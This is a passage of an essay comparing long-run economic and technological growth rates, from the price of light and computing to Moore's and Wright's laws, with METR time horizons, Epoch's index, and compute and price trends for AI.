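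Growth can be hyperbolic even if new ideas get harder to find. When Roodman adapted the estimate to his own model, in which research uses output instead of labour, he got a φ of about −3. With his illustrative settings, the economy still tends to explode as long as φ is above −9, because a larger output supports more of every input, including people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* likewise argues that feedback from output to population could have accelerated growth in the past. The same equations give no reason to expect acceleration once that feedback has gone. The future pace therefore depends heavily on whether the number of researchers can keep growing or machines can replace them.

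### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Michael Park and colleagues (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in the research itself. They used a score based on what later authors cite. Suppose that F later works cite a paper but none of the works in its reference list, B cite both, and R cite only works in its reference list. The paper's score is then

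(F − B) / (F + B + R).

A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary scores close to 1, and one that consolidates them scores close to −1. If 30 later works cite the paper but not its references, 20 cite both, and 50 cite only the references, the score is 0.1. Across 45 million papers, the average score, measured five years after publication, fell by 92% to 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Pat
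ent scores showed a similar decline.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, answered that the decline comes from missing data. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so B and R are both zero and the paper scores 1. Such entries are more common among older papers. Suppose that every properly recorded paper scores 0, and that the share of entries without references falls from 30% to 2%. The average score then falls from 0.30 to 0.02, although science hasn't changed.

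Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains in the critics' own data after excluding works without references. They may be right that some decline is real, but the reported fall of over 90% is now in doubt. Longer reference lists may also lower the score, because a later author is then more likely to cite at least one of the same works.

Even in the original results, the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. That looks more like a steady rate of breakthroughs among a growing number of ordinary papers than a decline in science.

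### Counting papers

According to figures Hanson cites from a 1963 book by the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined four publication databases in *Growth rates of modern science* (2021) and found that the scientific literature has grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, a doubling time of 17.3 years. A curve with four or five segments, each with its own growth rate, fitted the data better than a single exponential, and the breaks matched events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

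On these figures, the literature has grown roughly exponentially for over 250 years, and its doubling time has not kept shrinking as it would in hyperbolic growth. In 1750 it was growing several times as fast as the world economy, which then took around a century to double. Hanson cautiously suggests that networks of scientific specialists may be what distinguishes the industrial mode, since they were growing at the industrial pace before the economy did.

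But the number of papers doesn't directly measure knowledge. Researchers can split one result into three papers, and have good reason to when universities reward them for the number they publish. The growth rate also depends on what one counts. An earlier study by Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz (2015) counted the older works that modern papers cite, and found growth of 8 to 9% a year since the period between the world wars, doubling about every nine years. Researchers tend to cite recent work, so this method undercounts older work.

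Price's figures also suggest that knowledge grows more slowly than the literature. By his count, "important" discoveries doubled only every 20 years. Over 60 years, journals would multiply by 16 and important discoveries by 8, so the number of such discoveries per journal would halve. This count has the same weakness as a list of milestones, because someone has to judge which discoveries are important.

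### Which readings survive

The record rules out steady exponential growth from the Stone Age to the present. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Errors in the ancient estimates could not plausibly explain this more than thousandfold difference, since steady growth at 2% a year would require a starting population of far less than one person.

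The evidence also rules out a hyperbola for population that continues to the present day. It counts against a hyperbola for world output but doesn't rule one out, because growth since 1990 has been slower than the curve requires but might still pick up. A perfectly smooth acceleration up to 1900 is also unlikely, because growth in the 19th century was much faster than earlier growth implied.

For the time before about 1700, the data don't show whether growth rose in steps or accelerated gradually. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts only that the modern phase was much shorter and much faster than the earlier ones, and says that either reading could explain this. Better estimates of how many foragers lived between 100,000 and 10,000 BC would help most, since their population should have grown at a constant rate under Hanson's stepwise reading but at a rising rate under Kremer's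 gradual one.

Population growth has slowed. For technology, the evidence of rising costs is clearer than the evidence of a slowdown, and a few decades of slower growth are not enough to tell whether a long decline has begun or growth has paused as it did before.

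## How fast earlier technologies improved

World output has never grown by more than a few per cent a year for long, but some technologies have improved by 40% a year for decades while others barely changed. Judging whether AI is improving unusually fast requires comparing it with rates like these.

### The price of light

Light from a candle can be compared directly with light from an electric bulb, which makes lighting a convenient first example. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times, and Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his figures as working time. An old 60-watt bulb gives off 1,000 lumen-hours in about an hour and a quarter. By Nordhaus's estimates, a Babylonian had to work for more than 40 hours to buy that much light from a sesame-oil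 lamp. The same amount took a little over 5 hours' work in 1800, using tallow candles, and less than half a second in 1992, using a fluorescent bulb.

The labour price of light therefore halved about every 1,200 years between Babylonian times and 1800, and about every 12 years after that. The rate–interval effect can't explain the difference, because light became about 8 times cheaper in the first period and about 45,000 times cheaper in the second, even though the first was about 18 times as long. Part of the later fall came from higher wages, which made everything cheaper in working time, and the rest came from better lamps and cheaper energy.

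Official statistics missed most of this. Traditional price indexes track the prices of candles, gas and electricity, so they don't reflect a new lamp that gives more light from the same fuel. Nordhaus calculated that, since the beginning of the 19th century, these indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or about 3.5 to 4% a year over 192 years.

### Two centuries of computing

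In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared machines with people doing arithmetic by hand. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. He collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006.

Before the Second World War, calculating machines gained little speed relative to people. The best were 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and in 1946 an abacus champion in Tokyo still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. But between 1850 and 2006, the amount of computation a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, rose 7 trillion-fold, with most of the increase after 1945.

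Nordhaus's statistical test dated the break in the trend to 1944, although it could not clearly distinguish that year from nearby years. Computing improved by around 3% a year before the break, about as fast as the economy as a whole, and by 45% a year afterwards. These are logarithmic rates, so multiplying them by a million converts them to darwins. A logarithmic rate of 45% means a gain of 57% a year, or a doubling every 18 or 19 months.

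| Period | Fall in the cost of computing, logarithmic % a year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years |

The periods are nearly equal in length, so they can be compared fairly. Progress slowed for three decades, for reasons Nordhaus could not find, and then more than tripled in speed. The periods therefore don't show the steady shortening of doubling times that Kurzweil saw in his 49 calculating machines. The largest change came in the 1940s, when engineers replaced mechanical wheels with electronics and stored programs. This looks more like a jump to a higher growth rate than gradual acceleration.

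The early data are crude, and estimates of a single old machine's speed can differ by a factor of three. Over the 94 years before 1944, an error of that size would change the growth rate by only about one percentage point a year. A more serious concern is that Nordhaus had to link different tests, from adding columns of figures in 1900 to simulating physics in 2000. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this direct test and 410 billion times as fast on the linked index, so linking the tests seems to have introduced little error.

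The choice of what to price makes a bigger difference. Between 1990 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 18% a year relative to other prices. Nordhaus's estimate of the price of computing power fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. Government statisticians priced whole machines by their components, and buyers paid for much more than calculation. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a processor priced at $218.

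A technology can also improve quickly without mattering much to the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement would have contributed roughly 20 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

Nordhaus knew of no other good or service that had improved as quickly as computing power. Electricity, a popular comparison, improved much more slowly. It became 6% cheaper each year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, while computing power became 47% cheaper each year in the six decades after the Second World War.

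### The rates of other technologies

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent years measuring how typical such rates are. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) took a method they had first used on information technology and applied it to energy. They track what a technology does instead of a single device. For example, they measure how much energy a kilogram of storage can hold, whatever the type of battery, so the series continues when one design replaces another.

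They found that, over more than a century, information technologies improved by 19 to 37% a year, depending on the function, and energy technologies by 3 to 13%. At those rates, performance doubles every 2 to 4 years for information technologies and every 6 to 23 years for energy technologies. Neither group clearly levelled off. This supports Kurzweil's claim that a chain of S-curves can keep growing exponentially, at least for these functions and over this period, but the energy chain grew far more slowly than the one he often cites.

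Even among energy technologies, rates of improvement differ widely. The economist Miles Kimball's blog post *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) repeats a finding by J. Doyne Farmer's group that solar power costs 0.1% as much per watt as it did 70 years earlier, a halving every seven years. Nuclear power became more expensive over the same period.

Researchers have good performance records for only a few dozen technologies, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 domains, each covering inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. Then they looked for patent features that correlated with fast improvement in 30 technologies whose rates were already known. The best predictor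 was whether a technology's patents cite patents that are central to the whole citation network. One likely reason is that such technologies benefit more from advances elsewhere, as chipmaking did when better lasers made finer circuits possible.

MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the range of estimates in the published version.

| Technology | Estimated improvement a year | Doubling time |
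|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment (slowest) | 2% | 35 years |
| Robotics | 18.5% | 4.1 years |
| Average of all domains | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Computer chips | 36.5% or 42% | 2.2 or 2.0 years |
| Systems for exchanging information over several channels (fastest) | 216% | 7 months |

More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, so a small number of very fast ones raise the average. The two figures for chips come from the same article, one from a chart and one from a quotation from Magee. Most of the domains that improve faster than chips are based on software and algorithms. Fields with more patents did not generally improve faster.

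The lower estimates in this distribution are more trustworthy than the higher ones. The highest are for software, the field that includes AI, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software. There is therefore almost no data to check these estimates against. An estimate of 216% a year is an extrapolation from how patents cite one another, not an observation of a product becoming three times as good every year.

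### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. In 1965 he observed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every year since engineers first made such chips, and ten years later he predicted a somewhat slower pace. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost C falls by a fixed percentage each year:

C = C₀e^(−mt),

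where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline.

The engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes his reasoning. Factory workers become quicker with experience, waste less material and get better tools. Wright considered only the repeated production of one design, but others later applied his rule to technologies whose designs also improve. If x is the total number of units ever made,

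C = C₁x^(−w).

Every doubling of x then multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). When w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

The two laws can describe the same data equally well. If total production grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg. Suppose that total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 10.6% a year. The laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If total production began to double every four years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 5.4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10.6%.

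Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared these laws and several others on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the data available at various past dates, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts but Moore's was "not far behind". They also found that production had tended to grow exponentially, which explains the small difference. By their figures, the error on a logarithmic scale grows with the square of the time ahead, so it is typically four times as large for a 20-year forecast as for a ten-year one.

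*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law overestimated how fast costs would fall, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far Moore's law can be trusted, using data on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as falling by an average amount each year plus a random surprise. If the surprises are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, a forecaster with m years of past data who looks τ years ahead should expect a typical error of

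σ√(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the true trend. If σ is 0.1 and there are 20 years of data, forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 1.9 after twenty. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, one year's surprise can also affect the next, which usually makes the errors larger.

These tests show that past trends are a useful guide to future costs, but they don't show why costs fall. Greater production may lower costs, as Wright thought, but lower costs also attract more buyers, which raises production. Neither law accounts for research, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by employing ever more researchers.

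### How often progress jumps

Some inventions do not fit a smooth curve. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched for such inventions to learn how likely an abrupt advance in AI might be. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on the 37 trends the group had examined by then.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 60 units more than expected, the jump counts as 30 years. The report lists ten jumps that were clearly larger than 100 years and five that were between ten and 100 years.

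The ten include the steamship Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. The first nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. According to Discover, their gain in explosive power relative to weight equalled about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Some famous inventions produced no such jump on the chosen measure. According to AI Impacts, penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend.

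Jumps were probably much rarer in technology as a whole. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts first looked for inventions that seemed abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then chose measures to go with them, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. It therefore offers its result only as "a loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

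*A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that 32% of AI Impacts' trends had at least one large, clear jump. It also describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. Its author guesses that a third of those 12 would pass a stricter test like AI Impacts', which would lower the share to 8%.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slow fields. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a gain of just over 10% equals a century of progress. If it doubles every two years, a century of progress is a gain of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion times, which no single invention is likely to achieve. Even ten years of progress would take a 32-fold gain. A breakthrough in a field that already improves quickly can therefore be very important without counting as a large jump.

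The result also depends on the measure. By Nordhaus's figures, the typical calculating machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the typical one of 1900–1939, but the cost of computation fell only by a factor of 3.6 because the new machines were so expensive. At the earlier pace of 3% a year, those gains would have taken about 150 years for speed and about 40 for price. These are typical values for whole periods, so they don't show whether one machine was responsible. Computing differs from the case of a single record-breaking ship because its faster pace continued afterwards.

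A technology can also transform a market suddenly while improving at a steady rate. Kimball suggests that this happens when a fast-improving technology overtakes an established one. Suppose the old technology is 20 times as good and improves by 3% a year, while the new one improves by 19%. The new one needs about 21 years to catch up, and for most of that time few people have reason to buy it. Five years after catching up, it is twice as good, so buyers would see an abrupt change even though both rates stayed the same.

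### Computing in darwins

A steady doubling every two years is a rate of about 347,000 darwins, whether measured over one year or 50. Transistor counts come close to this. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first processor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 9.81, which over 29 years is a rate of 338,000 darwins. If the count had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached about 60 billion by 2021, and the largest ordinary chips that year had tens of billions.

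Over the same 50 years, Perreault's one-year rates and fitted slopes give

artefacts: 21,989 × 50^(−0.599) ≈ 2,100 darwins
animals: 14,707 × 50^(−0.793) ≈ 660 darwins.

| Quantity | Darwins over 50 years | Change in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, doubling every two years | 347,000 | 34 million-fold |
| Average technology, at 19% a year | 174,000 | 6,000-fold |
| Slowest technology, at 2% a year | 19,800 | 2.7-fold |
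| Dimensions of artefacts | 2,100 | 11% |
| Dimensions of animals | 660 | 3% |

On these figures, computing changed about 165 times as fast as artefacts and 525 times as fast as animals. Over a single year, the ratios would be only about 16 and 24, because the ups and downs in artefacts and animals would not yet have cancelled out.

The main flaw in this comparison is that it compares a measure of performance with physical dimensions. A pot's wall can't become 34 million times thicker and still work as part of a pot, but no similar limit applies to the number of transistors on a chip. It would be fairer to compare lengths with lengths. The smallest parts of a transistor shrank about 500-fold in 50 years, from about 10 micrometres in 1971 to roughly 20 nanometres. That is a rate of about 124,000 darwins, still some 60 times the rate for artefacts.

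Even this comparison favours computing, because chipmakers were trying to reduce the length of a transistor. Perreault used whatever dimensions archaeologists had recorded, and most of the objects' makers had no reason to keep changing them. Computing also has dimensions that have hardly changed, such as the size of the keys on a keyboard, which is still about the same as on a typewriter.

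## Whether AI is improving faster than earlier technologies

Computing power per dollar doubled about every 18 months for six decades, but several measures of AI have doubled every few months. Only some of these measure improvement in what AI models can do, while others measure how much computing and money companies put into the models.

### How METR turns test results into hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Engineers can count the transistors that Moore's law tracks, but METR plots a statistical estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

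*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. To measure this, METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, such as writing a function or training a small image classifier. Typically about four people try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

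METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, and the horizon is about 52 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar fivefold gap in their data.

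The calculation leaves out how long the model takes and what it costs to run. A model that solves a task for $1 counts the same as one that needs $1,000. Nordhaus's figures for computing, by contrast, mostly measured how much computing a dollar could buy.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170.

| Period covered | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth a year, newer tasks |
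|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later estimated the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend across the same models steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

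The periods in the table overlap, so the table doesn't directly show whether the doubling time kept shrinking, and comparing separate years is better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used the older tasks and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

METR's newer estimates can instead show progress slowing. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes about nine months later, a doubling every 80 days, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after that, a doubling every 113 days. But Opus 4.5's true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes, so it is uncertain whether progress sped up or slowed down.

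Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. They found that difficulty hardly rises at all across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially overall.

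Other errors affect the doubling time fairly little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the line on the chart without changing its slope. But if METR had assigned its best engineers to its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

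### Beyond 16 hours

METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which the model fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours.

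METR's estimates have become very uncertain for recent models. In early 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called values above 16 hours unreliable.

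Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level. The tasks can still measure improvement at 80% success, where Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's horizon at four hours. Marcus is right that a program that fails half the time is not reliable, but this matters less for measuring how fast AI is improving, as long as the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

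METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the first suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but a single round of tests can't show how fast judgement is improving.

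### Software tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about work. A program must be able to score them, few penalise a mistake heavily, and none requires dealing with other AI agents. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own circle. These objections are stronger against the number of hours than against the doubling time, unless AI is improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy work.

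METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models had far shorter time horizons when operating a computer through its screen than when writing code, and that self-driving cars were improving more slowly than AI coding. Judging AI progress by software tasks alone can therefore mislead, just as judging technological progress by computer chips alone can.

OpenAI has published a test on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on research tasks rose as follows.

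| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon more than doubled in seven months. A METR-style curve fitted to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but it lies well outside the range of these figures.

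This helps explain a dispute about how fast the horizon is growing. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and argues it is growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. Others look at the 50% horizon, which is growing almost as fast as METR's. On real work, the agents seem to be improving quickly at long tasks they used to fail, but they still make many mistakes on short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because people give agents different work as they learn what the agents can do.

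### What a point on Epoch's index means

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind the index assigns each AI an ability and each test a difficulty, and predicts the AI's result from the difference between the two. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. A later estimate put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so growth seems to have sped up once and then held steady. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts growth on OpenAI's own version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two versions use different tests and periods, so the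 small difference is weak evidence that growth has sped up again.

A rise from 8 to 15 points a year doesn't mean that AI became useful twice as fast. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such a claim needs a scale on which each point always stands for the same amount of improvement, and that nobody has one for AI. Suppose the best models in four successive years score 100, 108, 116 and 131. Progress seems to have sped up in the last year. Another scale could rank the same models in the same order but score them 100, 110, 120 and 130, which shows no acceleration.

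In Epoch's statistical model, a one-point gain multiplies the predicted odds of success on a given test by the same factor, whatever the starting score. The points are therefore evenly spaced in terms of test results, but an AI model's odds of passing a test need not track its value to people.

Measuring in hours doesn't entirely avoid this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of a task. If so, raising the horizon from one hour to 16 means cutting the chance of failure per hour from 50% to about 4%. The same change could be described as a 16-fold improvement in the horizon or as a less than twofold improvement in the chance of success per hour, from 50% to 96%.

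The index and the horizon are consistent with each other. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 4.3 months, and the earlier 8 points a year would double it every seven or eight months. The rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures, so this consistency is not independent confirmation.

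A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee competent work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Computing power and better methods

The amount of computing that companies use to train their largest models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every five months. In 2024, Epoch estimated the rate at fourfold and compared it with the fastest periods of three earlier expansions.

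| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power capacity, 2001–2010 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Mobile phone use, 1980–1987 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Human genome sequencing, 2008–2015 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute, as estimated in 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months |

The comparison favors the older technologies, because it uses their best years but a longer average for AI. But all four rows count how much of something people built or used. A company can, for example, raise training compute tenfold by buying ten times as many chips, even if neither the chips nor the models have improved in design.

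Better methods also let researchers reach the same result with less computing. Researchers from Epoch and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Even the slower rate, about 80% a year, is well above the 57% a year that Nordhaus found for computing after 1944.

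MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies technological progress, argued in 2025 that much of this gain depends on scale. Some methods, such as the neural-network design behind today's language models, save a lot of computing in large models but little in small ones. Researchers who kept working with small models would have seen far slower progress. Part of what looks like improvement in methods therefore required spending more on computing, so it can be misleading to multiply growth in computing by growth in efficiency as if the two were separate.

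### Falling prices

Prices are closer to what Nordhaus measured, since they reflect what a buyer gets for a dollar. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. MIT FutureTech estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed roughly threefold of that to better methods.

The gap exists partly because a price can be for a unit of text or for a finished piece of work. Epoch tracked the price of a token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens. If tokens become 50 times cheaper but an answer takes ten times as many, the answer becomes only five times cheaper. The cost of an answer is the right figure to compare with Nordhaus's price of light, because he priced the light people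 used rather than the fuel that produced it.

The highest estimates also come from short periods. A company can charge a lot for the first model that passes a test, and competitors may undercut it within months. Buyers do save money, but annualizing a few months of price cuts overstates how fast prices fall in the long run. Even the lowest of these estimates, a fivefold fall each year, is much faster than the rate in computing's best decade, 1985–1995, when costs roughly halved each year. But the price record for comparable AI models covers only a few years, while computing kept improving for more than 60.

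### How much of the speed money bought

AI companies' spending has grown rapidly, so part of their progress may reflect that spending and not faster improvement in the technology. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a dollar bought about 2.1 times as much compute as the year before (5 / 2.4), and more than half of the growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

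Better chips account for only some of the rest. Epoch estimates that their performance per dollar improved by around 30% a year, slower than computing's average since the 1940s. Engineers probably gained much of the remainder by using less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for training AI.

Companies also had to spend money to improve earlier technologies, but the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found works out to only about 7% a year, which an industry can sustain for decades. If the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from $100 million to more than $600 billion in ten years. If spending growth has to slow before then, training compute will also grow more slowly, and AI progress would depend much more on better chips and methods.

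Progress per dollar still looks fast. MIT FutureTech estimates that better methods bring a threefold gain each year, which is about 2.4 times computing's post-war rate in logarithmic terms, before counting cheaper chips. That gain also depends on investment, because companies spend heavily on the research that finds those methods. Nobody has published a count of AI researchers and their experiments good enough for a calculation like Bloom's.

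Running the models has also become more expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Agents may be accomplishing more partly because they are allowed to work longer, and METR's time horizons don't account for the added cost.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest recent claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company and draws on internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the factor was 1.9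 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right if the extra money went to things other than computing, such as staff and training data. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

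The factor of 1.9 has other weaknesses. METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with the leading models for part of the time, and a company that is behind can improve faster than the field. The steady 14 points a year on Epoch's index, which covers every company's public models, is consistent with that explanation, but it would also be consistent with an acceleration that began inside one company and had not yet reached the public models.

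### Use and earnings

Business use of AI has grown far more slowly than the models have improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. That is about 35% a year, a rate that would double the share in a little over two years.

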